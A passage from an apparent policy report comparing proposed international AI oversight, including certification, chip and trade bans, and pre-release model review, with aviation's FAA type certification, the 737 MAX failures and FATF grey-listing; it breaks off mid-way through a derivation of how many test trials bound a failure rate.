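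The chip ban would be easier to enforce because chips are physical objects, only one owner can possess a given chip at a time, and a few companies dominate the supply chain. A country that can neither make nor buy advanced chips will struggle to train frontier models. It may still have old chips, though, and the proposal leaves open how far better algorithms would make up for outdated hardware.

### Whether trade law permits the ban

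World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally stop governments from discriminating arbitrarily between foreign suppliers, with exceptions for protecting life and health and for essential security interests. They also favour technical requirements that follow international standards, which an IAIO could provide. Trager and colleagues concluded that the bans would probably be lawful, but noted that lawyers dispute whether existing trade agreements cover AI.

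The bans might have to pass a "necessity test", in which a WTO panel weighs the importance of the public interest at stake, how much the bans contribute to it, how severely they restrict trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. The authors thought the danger to human life would satisfy the first factor and help justify the trade restriction. They said the other two factors would depend on how governments designed the bans.

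If importers cannot trace AI through a supply chain, or if people can download the banned model anyway, the ban does little for safety and becomes harder to justify.

An alternative to certifying countries is to test individual models. The ban would exclude a model from a country with a weak regulator even if its developer were careful and an independent laboratory in a certified country had tested it thoroughly. The developer's government could argue that importing countries should accept the test instead, since this would restrict trade less. The IAIO's supporters would then have to show that one test of a model cannot replace continuing supervision of the company that trains, updates and sells it. They might well succeed, but they would need evidence for this claim, because the risk to human life alone would not settle the argument.

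### What a financial listing does to a country

Countries have not yet imposed AI trade bans of this kind, so the closest evidence comes from FATF. Its "grey list" names countries that have serious weaknesses in their controls on money laundering and have agreed to fix them. Its "black list" names countries that have failed to do enough and are not cooperating. Grey-listing does not legally restrict any transaction, but foreign banks may still cut back their business with a listed country because it requires more checks and carries more regulatory risk.

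Trager and colleagues cited FATF as a success. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, though they accepted that it is hard to tell whether money laundering fell. They also noted that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew enormously. This comparison, like ICAO's own, cannot separate the effect of oversight from that of better technology.

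Estimates of the financial damage from grey-listing vary widely. Kida and Paetzold (2021) used machine learning to measure it in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper. They found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP, according to White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) estimated a smaller loss, 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study for the Inter-American Development Bank.

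The effect of listing is difficult to isolate because FATF lists countries whose weak regulation may already have put investors off. Banks may also pull back during the evaluation, before FATF publishes its decision. Lagarda and Verastegui first compared each country's financial flows around the time of listing with the flows they would have expected without it, based on economic variables that an algorithm selected from a large set. They then looked for a sudden change on the publication date, because a country's underlying weaknesses would not have changed overnight. Inflows dropped at that point by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points, which suggests that the listing itself causes some of the decline.

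Their review of earlier research gives reason for caution. One study of 38 tax havens between 2000 and 2007 found that listing had little systematic effect on their share of global financial activity. Another, which used monthly data from the SWIFT payment network, found that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments, with no consistent change in the payments they sent.

These results support the case for the IAIO in one respect: they show that private companies can impose economic costs on a listed country even when no treaty obliges them to. Cloud providers, chip suppliers and large corporate customers might treat an uncertified country much as banks treat a grey-listed one. However, cross-border payments usually need a bank at each end, while a developer can publish a model's weights without help from any firm that fears a regulator.

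Lagarda and Verastegui also found that the damage was concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. If AI certification worked the same way, it would put the most pressure on countries that depend on foreign technology and the least on those that train the most capable models.

Removal from the list brought back only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. Similarly, an AI developer that lost its foreign customers might not get them back when its government earned a certificate. The risk of lasting damage gives governments a strong reason to avoid losing certification, but less reason to regain it quickly once they have lost it. It also makes a mistaken refusal more harmful.

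None of these estimates shows that listing reduces crime. One study cited in the review argues that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. An AI ministry could also comply superficially, by hiring staff and publishing guidance before each audit without supervising developers more closely.

### Countries too large to exclude

An import ban deters a country only if the countries imposing it can do without its exports. In 2022, according to figures reproduced in the 2023 report, private investors put about $47 billion into AI in the United States, $13 billion in China and $4 billion in Britain. If an IAIO refused to certify the United States, it would be asking its members to give up the largest source of AI products and access to many American customers, and few governments would agree.

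The proposal would give the leading countries more say in the IAIO, through reserved board seats, weighted votes or decisions by consensus, in the hope of keeping them inside. It does not claim that the IAIO could force a superpower to comply. According to the proposal, these countries also share some interests, such as preventing a global catastrophe and stopping smaller groups from threatening them with openly available models. But a government given enough say to make membership attractive could probably also stop the IAIO from refusing it a certificate.

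ICAO could publicly criticise Russia but could not make it accept the criticism, and such disputes harm the institution. ICAO's legal director said in September 2026 that geopolitical disputes increasingly distract its governing bodies from work on standards, according to CAPA's *ICAO director of legal affairs* (2026). Geopolitical rivalry would probably affect an AI organisation from the start. The Straits Times listed competition between the United States and China, and disagreement about which AI risks matter most, among the main obstacles to an aviation-style regime.

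Certification could still be useful if both countries joined but never faced a serious threat of exclusion. A developer that disliked its home regulator could not move to a country with lax rules and keep its customers and chip suppliers. The IAIO would then do more to prevent regulatory havens than to supervise the countries where most frontier developers already work.

### An "ICAO for AI" without the chip ban

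*Look to the Skies*, a November 2026 essay in the newsletter Regroup Playbook, makes a more modest case for copying ICAO. It recommends dividing responsibilities as in 1944. A global body for AI would work on safety and on making national systems compatible, while governments would settle export controls and access to computing power in bilateral deals or small coalitions.

The essay argues that this would help business as well as safety. Companies face rising costs from differing national standards, and firms that audit AI models want a recognised global benchmark, which does not yet exist. It also points out that aviation's rules have lasted from propeller planes to jets that can land themselves, so common standards need not stop a technology from advancing.

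This version avoids much of the trouble with the IAIO's levers, since governments could agree on how to test a model without first agreeing on who may buy chips. But it also gives up the more enforceable of the two levers. If the AI body dealt only with safety and left all commercial penalties to others, a government might join, vote for the standards and do little to apply them.

Safety and commerce may also be harder to separate in AI than they were in 1944. A rule that makes a developer test a model for three months before release could let a competitor take its lead, and a limit on training would restrict the leading companies most. Governments could more easily agree on definitions, test methods and a common format for reporting incidents. Much of this would be useful, but it would leave the most disputed decisions to the bilateral deals.

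The United Nations High-level Advisory Body on AI called ICAO and the IMO "another imperfect analogy" in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). It observed that transport technologies are well established, that their civilian uses are easy to separate from military ones, and that both industries already have a network of national regulators. It mentioned FATF and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the financial system, as examples of how to encourage compliance without a treaty.

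The objection about military use is the hardest to answer, because it concerns the boundary on which the IAIO proposal depends. Governments can fix the lack of regulators, and Trager and colleagues assumed that the leading AI countries would build theirs first. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) offers one measure of countries' progress. It grades their oversight of AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf, from S down to D, and the top grade requires evidence of regulatory action as well as rules. It also records whether countries recognise each other's certification and review AI services from abroad. But the assessment relies on public searches, so it cannot test a regulator's staff and records as an ICAO audit can.

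The advisory body did not recommend a new agency. It said nobody had yet made the case for one with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that member states showed little interest in an expensive new organisation. It thought governments might need to reconsider if, for example, developers seemed likely to produce uncontrollable AI, or if people deployed systems that nobody could trace to an owner. Such an agency could then draw on the experience of ICAO and other organisations.

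*World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that 22 leaders asked UN members in September 2026 to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them.

### Inspectors or a smaller club

Some proposals would send international inspectors to the developers themselves. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 an authority like the IAEA that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely companies deploy them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an agency that, like the IAEA, would set safeguards, monitor and inspect, and spread the benefits of the technology.

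Direct inspection would address a weakness in the IAIO that certification cannot remove. A leading developer's home regulator has reasons to be lenient, since its government may value the company's taxes, exports and military usefulness. The IAIO would see the regulator's files and staff but not the model. If the regulator had overlooked a dangerous capability, or agreed not to look for it, an audit of its procedures might find nothing wrong. An inspector who could test the model would have a better chance of finding the capability.

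Trager and colleagues replied that under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the IAEA verifies the declarations only of countries without nuclear weapons. An AI inspectorate would have to examine the most powerful countries, whose developers have the most secrets to protect. The IAEA also refers violations to the UN Security Council, where politics can delay any response. *Look to the Skies* adds that people can copy and modify AI far more easily than nuclear material, which makes nuclear-style verification nearly impossible.

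Easy copying is a problem for the IAIO too, because neither a national nor an international regulator can recall a published model. Large data centres are easier to find, and either kind of inspector could visit them, so the choice between the two depends mostly on whether governments fear a foreign inspector more than they distrust each other's regulators. A government might accept foreign inspectors in exchange for something valuable, as countries accepted IAEA safeguards in return for help with civilian nuclear energy. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a 2025 proposal by Robinson for a "Grand Bargain" of this sort, with immediate talks between the United States and China to establish an initial agency by 2028.

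Other proposals start with fewer countries. A club of allies could agree more quickly, and its members would be more willing to share sensitive information or accept one another's judgement without seeing the evidence. Trager and colleagues considered this the alternative closest to their own proposal, and thought a club could apply stricter rules among its members while a global body maintained minimum standards. In their shorter summary, they suggest that the IAIO might begin with a few major countries and use trade to get the rest to join.

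Countries outside a club would have less reason to see its standards as legitimate, since they had no part in writing them. The effect of trade pressure would also depend on who was left out. A club of the United States, Europe and Japan could put heavy pressure on a country like Morland, but against China it would have to rely mainly on withholding chips, which would become less effective as China learned to make its own.

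## How a new aircraft type is approved

An ICAO audit examines a regulator's laws, staff and procedures. One of the hardest jobs those staff can have is deciding whether a new aircraft design is safe enough to fly. In the United States, the FAA does this with more than 1,300 engineers, scientists, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists. According to the FAA, certifying a new type takes between five and nine years, and a new version of an existing type usually takes three to five.

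### From application to type certificate

Under the US federal regulations published online in the eCFR, anyone may apply for a type certificate. An application for an aircraft needs only a three-view drawing and whatever basic data the designer has. The applicant must also write a certification plan. The FAA's *Order 8110.4C* (2017), a manual for the agency's staff, requires the plan to state which rules apply, how the applicant will show that the design meets them, and what the applicant will build for testing. On a complex project, the applicant can fill in details later but must complete the plan before the main compliance work begins.

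The FAA and the applicant then settle the certification basis, the fixed list of requirements for this design. It normally consists of the rules in force on the day of application, so a company doesn't have to redesign a half-finished aircraft every time the FAA changes a rule. But an application for a large airliner expires after five years unless the FAA agrees at the outset to a longer period. Suppose a manufacturer applies in January 2027 under the standard limit and finishes in January 2034. It can extend its application, but the design must then meet the rules in force on some date within the last five years, so January 2029 at the earliest, which means it must meet any rule the FAA tightened in 2027 or 2028.

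When existing rules don't cover a feature that is new to aviation, the FAA writes special conditions, which are extra requirements meant to make the feature as safe as the ordinary rules would. It did this in 2007 for the large lithium-ion batteries on Boeing's 787. The FAA can also accept a design that breaks an ordinary rule if other features make up for the difference. It also grants exemptions, some of them temporary.

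For each requirement, the FAA and the company agree on a means of compliance, such as a ground test, a flight test, a calculation or a comparison with an approved design. They also decide which findings FAA staff will make and which the FAA will delegate to people at the company.

Producing and checking the evidence takes longer than any other phase, according to *Aircraft certification*, a guide from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA. Before an official test, inspectors check that the test aircraft or part matches the drawings, because otherwise the test would reveal little about the design. The company flies the aircraft first and reports its results. If these satisfy the FAA, it authorises official flight tests. Other specialists assess how airlines will operate and maintain the type. The aircraft must also fly for at least 150 hours, or 300 if it has a new type of turbine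 engine, to show that it works reliably.

Finally, the company certifies in writing that it has met every requirement. If the FAA agrees, and finds nothing else that makes the aircraft unsafe for its category, the rules entitle the company to its certificate, even if the FAA thinks there are already enough aircraft of that kind.

### From one design to a fleet

A type certificate covers only the design. To build aircraft for sale, the manufacturer also needs a production approval, which covers its factory and quality controls. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which requires an inspection of that aircraft and its records.

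A well-designed aircraft can still be unsafe if it is built incorrectly. In January 2024, a panel blew off an almost new Boeing 737 MAX 9 during an Alaska Airlines flight because four bolts meant to hold it in place were missing. The FAA-approved design included the bolts, but Boeing delivered the aircraft without them.

A manufacturer that changes a certified design can usually apply for an amended type certificate. Another company can get a supplemental type certificate for its own change, such as converting a passenger jet into a freighter. The applicant needs a new certificate only if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate practically the whole aircraft again. Under eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, the applicant must show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the airworthiness requirements. Unaffected areas can often stay under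 older rules. This saves so much work that manufacturers update old designs for decades. The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, is an amended version of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967.

Some faults appear only after an aircraft enters service. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that probably exists in other aircraft of the same type, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect or replace a part, change a procedure or stop flying until the manufacturer has a fix. Regulators abroad usually adopt the directives of the State of Design. In January 2013, after batteries failed on two 787s within two weeks, the FAA used a directive to ground the type in the United States.

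### Where "one in a billion" comes from

Aircraft parts fail all the time, so the rules for airliners require that the more harm a failure would do, the less often it may happen. The FAA's guidance on these rules, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sets out the scale. It applies to "failure conditions", meaning effects on the aircraft or the people in it, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, which several different broken parts might cause.

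| Severity | Effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | About 10^-3 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10^-5 or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10^-7 or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10^-9 or less |

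The limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion flight hours, dates from the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that a severe accident happened about once in every million flight hours, and that roughly a tenth of these accidents resulted from the design of aircraft systems. They concluded that such failures should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours:

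10^-6 × 0.1 = 10^-7

To check this total directly, engineers would have had to calculate the probability of every hazard and add them all up, which the regulators considered impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

10^-7 ÷ 100 = 10^-9

The FAA adopted the figure in 1982 and has kept it. It has always been a rule of thumb, because the regulators assumed the hundred conditions for convenience. If an aircraft had a thousand conditions, each at the limit, together they would cause one accident in a million hours, which is the entire accident rate the British started from.

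The figure can also conflict with the FAA's definition in words, under which a catastrophic failure condition is not expected to occur during the operating life of all aircraft of the type. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would fly 90 million hours. A single failure condition at the limit would have about a 9% chance of occurring in that time, and a hundred such conditions would cause about nine accidents on average. A real design may do far better than the limit, and the FAA warns that its figures are not accident-rate goals.

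Nobody tests an aircraft for a billion hours. Engineers calculate the probability from the failure rates of its parts. For example, if each of two pumps fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is

10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10

This is well within the limit. But if one pump failure in a hundred has a cause that stops both pumps, such as contaminated fluid, the probability of losing both rises to about 10^-7, a hundred times the limit.

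Because such calculations can go wrong, the rules also forbid any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA makes exceptions only for failures that any experienced engineer would dismiss as unrealistic. It won't accept a calculation that experience contradicts. Boeing had calculated that a 787 battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. When two batteries failed in 2013, the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours.

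### Why software gets a level instead of a probability

Engineers can estimate how often pumps fail because pumps wear out and engineers record their failures. Software, which doesn't wear out, fails because someone wrote the wrong instruction or asked for the wrong behaviour, and every copy contains the mistake from the first flight. A backup computer running the same program will make the same mistake in the same circumstances, so engineers can't estimate the chance of both computers failing by multiplying their separate probabilities, as they can for pumps.

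Testing cannot show that the probability of failure is this small either. To show with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would have to run it for about three billion hours without a failure. This would take 10,000 simulators about 34 years, and the testers would have to start again whenever the program changed.

The FAA accepts in its guidance that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, because nobody can work out all the states it could be in. An applicant may instead use development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting errors in requirements, design and implementation. The process must be stricter where a failure would do more harm.

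The usual standard for software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. A program gets design assurance level A if its failure could be catastrophic, B if hazardous, C if major, D if minor and E if it would not affect safety. Developers must meet 71 objectives at level A, 26 at level D and none at level E. At level A, someone other than the programmer must do much of the checking, and tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Developers must also trace the code back to written requirements, which is difficult with a trained neural network.

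A design assurance level describes how carefully a company developed its software. It doesn't measure how often the software will fail, and it offers little protection if the requirements are wrong or if somebody has underestimated the harm a failure could cause. The software on the 737 MAX worked as Boeing had designed it, but the design was dangerous.

### Why the FAA delegates

FAA staff could not check every drawing and test themselves. US law lets the agency delegate some of this work to qualified outsiders, and regulators have done so since the 1920s. Under an Organization Designation Authorization, a group of the manufacturer's own employees makes compliance findings on the FAA's behalf.

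These employees often know the design better than a government engineer could. The FAA says that delegation gives it more expertise to draw on, that its own staff remain directly involved with new and novel features, and that it has never let companies certify themselves. Congress has repeatedly told the agency to streamline certification by delegating more. The danger is that the people checking the aircraft for the government are paid by a company that loses money if they delay approval.

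### The 737 MAX

Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in January 2012 and received an amended type certificate in March 2017. The FAA calls the design changes from the previous 737 "major" on one web page and "minor" in its *Airworthiness Certification*.

The MAX had larger engines, mounted higher and further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. At first MCAS worked only in unusual manoeuvres at high speed and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. It could activate repeatedly, and it relied on one sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air.

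Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, not catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. The rule against single failures applies to catastrophic conditions, so this classification allowed Boeing to rely on one sensor.

The assumption about pilots was weak. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses without simulating a faulty sensor. In a real flight, a faulty sensor would also set off several other warnings, making the problem harder to recognise. In 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

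Boeing also did not tell airline pilots about MCAS. In 2016 it asked the FAA officials responsible for pilot training to let it leave MCAS out of the manual. They agreed, unaware that Boeing had made it more powerful. Boeing had a financial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training officials.

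On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor activated MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 soon after it left Jakarta. The crew countered the system more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that told crews how to respond but did not mention MCAS. In December FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

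Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. China's regulator grounded the MAX the next day, before any other national authority. Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March, while the FAA still said it had no basis for a grounding. The FAA ordered one on 13 March, a few hours after Canada, and it lasted 20 months. Regulators who would normally have relied on the State of Design had decided not to wait for it.

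### What the inquiries found

Indonesian investigators named nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash, including reliance on one sensor, a lack of information for pilots and a replacement sensor that a repair shop had calibrated wrongly. A review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators found that Boeing's certification documents had not presented MCAS as a complete system, which made it harder for FAA staff to understand what it could do. The reviewers also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

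In September 2020 the majority staff of the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's faulty technical assumptions and lack of openness, and the FAA's grossly insufficient oversight. They found that Boeing employees with delegated authority had failed to pass important information to the agency.

An advisory committee appointed by the transportation secretary had been less critical that January, concluding that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process and that certifying the MAX as a new type would not necessarily have made it safer. This may well be true, but it is a weak defence, because the FAA could follow every step and still approve a dangerous aircraft if the process let Boeing assess the danger of its own software using an untested assumption about pilots.

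Delegation explains only part of the failure. The FAA says its own experts flight-tested the controls, including MCAS. Government engineers might have approved the same design if they had accepted Boeing's classification. But they would have had more reason to question that classification if the Boeing employees who knew about the 2012 simulator test had told them about it.

### What Congress changed

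In December 2020 Congress passed the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*. The act requires manufacturers of airliners to tell the FAA about any system that can change the aircraft's flight path or speed without a command from the crew, and to explain how that system can fail. The FAA may not delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour. It must also approve each employee who joins a manufacturer's delegated unit. To carry out another of the act's instructions, the FAA emphasised in its 2024 guidance on system safety that applicants should clearly document certain failures and how quickly pilots would respond.

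The act kept delegation but tried to make the delegated employees more independent. Since September 2022 the FAA has required their companies to investigate every allegation of interference with their work and report the results. The employees may also speak to FAA certification officials at any time.

Freeing them from their employer's influence altogether is harder. The act required a panel of 24 experts to review Boeing's safety culture, and in February 2024 the panel made 53 recommendations to Boeing and the FAA. It found that Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit in a way that reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but the company could still retaliate through decisions about pay and the order of layoffs.

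### Accepting another country's certificate

Because Article 33 does not cover designs, each country's regulator decides whether to accept a foreign type certificate, through a process called validation. For example, EASA certifies European designs while the FAA and Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, validate them in parallel. EASA also validates American designs. The validating regulator can concentrate on new features and on differences between the two countries' rules. This can spare manufacturers years of duplicate testing while still giving the validating regulator a chance to catch the other regulator's mistakes.

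John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, said in the Canadian Press' *Fact File* (2026) that Canadian officials had essentially rubber-stamped the 737 MAX. He said they have examined American designs much more closely since the crashes. Staff retirements and transfers have added to the delays.

One of these delays became a trade dispute. The FAA had certified four Gulfstream business jets (the G500 in 2018, the G600 in 2019, the G700 in 2024 and the G800 in 2025), but Canada had approved none of them. Gradek said Canadian officials worried that fuel could freeze in the aircraft's systems in very cold conditions. The FAA itself had temporarily exempted the G700 and G800, giving Gulfstream until the end of 2026 to prove that the planes worked properly when ice might form in the fuel system.

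On 29 January 2026 President Trump announced that he was decertifying all aircraft made in Canada, including the Global Express jets of Gulfstream's Canadian rival Bombardier. He also threatened a 50% tariff on Canadian aircraft until Canada certified Gulfstream's latest business jets. Maruf and Isidore (2026) reported in *Trump says he’s decertifying Canada-made aircraft and threatens 50% tariffs* that no president had ever decertified an aircraft directly and that it was unclear whether he had the power. Decertifying all Canadian aircraft would have hurt American airlines, which used 648 Canadian-built regional jets for more than 2,600 scheduled flights a day. White House officials later limited the threat to new aircraft, according to Castanet's *Canada green-lights latest Gulfstream business jets after Trump tariff threat*. That limit exempted more than 5,400 Canadian-built planes and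 helicopters already registered in the United States.

Canada certified the G500 and G600 on 15 February (Canadian Press, *Feds certify Gulfstream G500 and G600 jets*, 2026) and the other two models eight days later. The United States did not go ahead with the decertification or the tariff, according to The Tribune's *No more selling Bombardier*.

Steven MacKinnon, Canada's transport minister, denied that anything improper had happened. He said the applications had been at various stages and that he did not get involved in certification. But Gradek thought the threat had changed Transport Canada's position, and the timing supports him. All four approvals came within a month of the threat. AP (2026) reported that when Canada approved the G700 and G800, Gulfstream still had until the end of the year to satisfy the FAA about ice. The timing does not prove that Canada lowered its standards, since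 its officials might have been close to finishing. Richard Leblanc, a professor of governance at York University, urged Transport Canada to explain what had changed.

Trump accused Canada of being the first to misuse certification, by delaying approval of Gulfstream jets to protect Bombardier. Gradek rejected this and pointed to the fuel problem. Such accusations are hard to settle because they depend on technical judgements that few outsiders can check. A regulator needs to be free to reject a foreign design it considers unsafe, as the MAX showed, but a government could use the same freedom to keep out a competitor.

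In September, as the wider trade dispute grew worse, Trump declared that Bombardier could no longer sell its jets in the United States unless it built them there. He did not explain how he would block aircraft that the FAA had approved. The threat caused political trouble in Kansas, where Bombardier employs about 1,500 people and Republican senator Roger Marshall faced a difficult election. Trump dropped the threat in October and promised to look after the company's Kansas workers, according to Reuters' *Trump drops threats against Canadian jet maker Bombardier, citing U.S. jobs* (2026). Gulfstream gained four Canadian certificates in the dispute, and Bombardier kept all its American ones.

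## Approving AI models the way aircraft are approved

The FAA must approve an aircraft's design before aircraft of that design can carry passengers. A developer in the United States or the European Union can release a frontier model without a regulator's permission. China's internet regulator reviews public chatbots before launch, but mostly for their political and social content. Since 2023 several people have proposed that Western governments require approval for frontier models too, and a bill that comes close to requiring it reached Congress in November 2026.

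### From licences to a 60-day review

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate subcommittee a new agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away from a company that broke its safety standards. Two months later Anderljung and colleagues set out a fuller scheme in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). Developers would have to register with a regulator, assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine it and keep monitoring it afterwards. The regulator might enforce these standards by licensing the release of frontier models, or even their development.

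The idea then lost support. A 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, but did not become law. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 expressly rejects mandatory licensing. It tells agencies to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers could let the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026).

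Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026 to make such a review compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, access to certain models before their first release and again after any substantial modification. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. Gottheimer argued that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

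Under the bill, a developer could release its model if the NSA missed the deadline, whereas a new aircraft type cannot enter service until the FAA has made its findings. The deadline would protect developers from an agency that never answers, but it could also allow the release of a dangerous model because the NSA was too overworked to review it in time.

### Which steps have a counterpart

The NSA's review would copy only part of type certification. The table lists the main steps in certifying an aircraft and the closest existing or proposed counterpart to each for a frontier model.

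| Step for an aircraft | Nearest counterpart for a frontier model |
|---|---|
| Certification plan | The developer's account of its training, safety tests and release plans |
| Certification basis | None |
| Special conditions for new features | None, because there are no ordinary requirements to add to |
| Agreed means of compliance | Tests for dangerous capabilities, which developers and testers mostly choose for themselves |
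| Delegated findings | Outside auditors or verifiers |
| Check that the test aircraft matches the drawings | Check that the released model is the one that testers examined |
| Flight tests | Tests before release |
| Type certificate | None in the United States or the European Union |
| Airworthiness certificate for each aircraft | Little need, because copies of a model are identical |
| Amended type certificate | New assessment after a substantial modification |
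| Airworthiness directive | Order to correct, restrict or withdraw a model |
| Validation by foreign regulators | None, because there is no certificate to accept |

Checking that each copy matches the approved design is easier for AI than for aircraft. Someone has to inspect each finished aircraft for mistakes like the missing bolts on the 737 MAX 9, whereas a developer can copy a model exactly and a tester can confirm with a quick calculation that two files are identical. But customers rarely use the model alone. The developer adds instructions, filters and tools such as a web browser, and changing any of these can change how the system behaves even if the model's file stays the same. An inspector would therefore need to check the whole system.

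The missing certification basis is a bigger obstacle because many other steps depend on it. For example, a company and a regulator can't agree on how to show compliance until the requirements have been written.

### What a model would have to comply with

*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes what governments would need before they could certify AI. Laws state general aims, and standards turn these into requirements. Standard procedures and measuring tools then let different assessors test a system in the same way, and certifiers confirm the result. Agarwal and Nene find that standard assessment procedures and certification processes are often missing. The European Union's AI Act, for example, may require a developer to assess whether a high-risk system is fair but not specify the method, benchmark or tools.

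Standards bodies have made more progress on narrow tasks. They have published methods for measuring how accurately a system classifies things and for testing the robustness of image-recognition services. A regulator could use these methods as part of the certification basis for an image-recognition product, but they would not help the regulator decide how reliably a general-purpose model must refuse to help someone build a weapon.

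The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would fill this gap with a very general test. It would hold the largest developers to "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill, this means enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

Aircraft designers must meet the same limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours however useful the aircraft is. Under the bill, by contrast, a developer could defend a larger risk by predicting larger benefits, such as new medicines. Two competent assessors could get the same results from the same tests and still disagree about whether the model was acceptable, because they expected different benefits from it.

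Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, counts the bill's lack of a prescribed testing method as a strength, because any method written into law would soon be out of date. This is a good reason to keep tests out of statutes, but a weaker reason to have no common tests at all. The FAA writes its detailed requirements as regulations, which it can revise without asking Congress, and then fixes which requirements apply to each application.

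### Open-ended uses and frequent changes

Even with an agreed list of tests, regulators would have to deal with uses that the developer did not foresee. An aircraft's approval comes with limits, such as those on weight, speed and altitude, and engineers judge how serious a failure would be within those limits. A general-purpose model has no comparable limits. If it invents a fact, the result might be a poor school essay or a wrong dose of medicine, depending on who asked and why. The regulator therefore can't classify the mistake as minor or catastrophic by studying the model alone.

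The developer can also change the model far more often than Boeing changes an aircraft. Suppose it releases a substantial modification every three months, and each one goes through a 60-day review. Some version would be under review for about two-thirds of the year, and customers would wait two months for every improvement, including safety improvements.

Aviation regulators save time on modified designs by examining only the change and the areas it affects. If a manufacturer fits new seats, engineers can usually explain why the rudder works as before. Isolating a change is much harder in machine learning, because further training can adjust the numbers throughout a model. A developer that trains a model to write better software can't assume that its answers about chemistry are unaffected. The safest course would be to repeat every test, or at least a large sample of them, though repeating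 them all is expensive.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department decide which modifications are substantial. The bill's examples are enabling a new way to fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular purpose), releasing its weights and adding a new feature, if the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. These triggers are sensible, but they concern how a developer deploys the model. Many small rounds of training, none significant alone, could add up to a very different model without an obvious moment to test it again.

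### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose testers run a model many times and see no dangerous failure. What they can conclude depends on how many times they ran it.

If the model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below p, testers need enough trials that a model failing at rate p would have only a 5% chance of passing them all:

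(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

The top of this fraction is about −3. When p is small, the bottom is very close to −p. So

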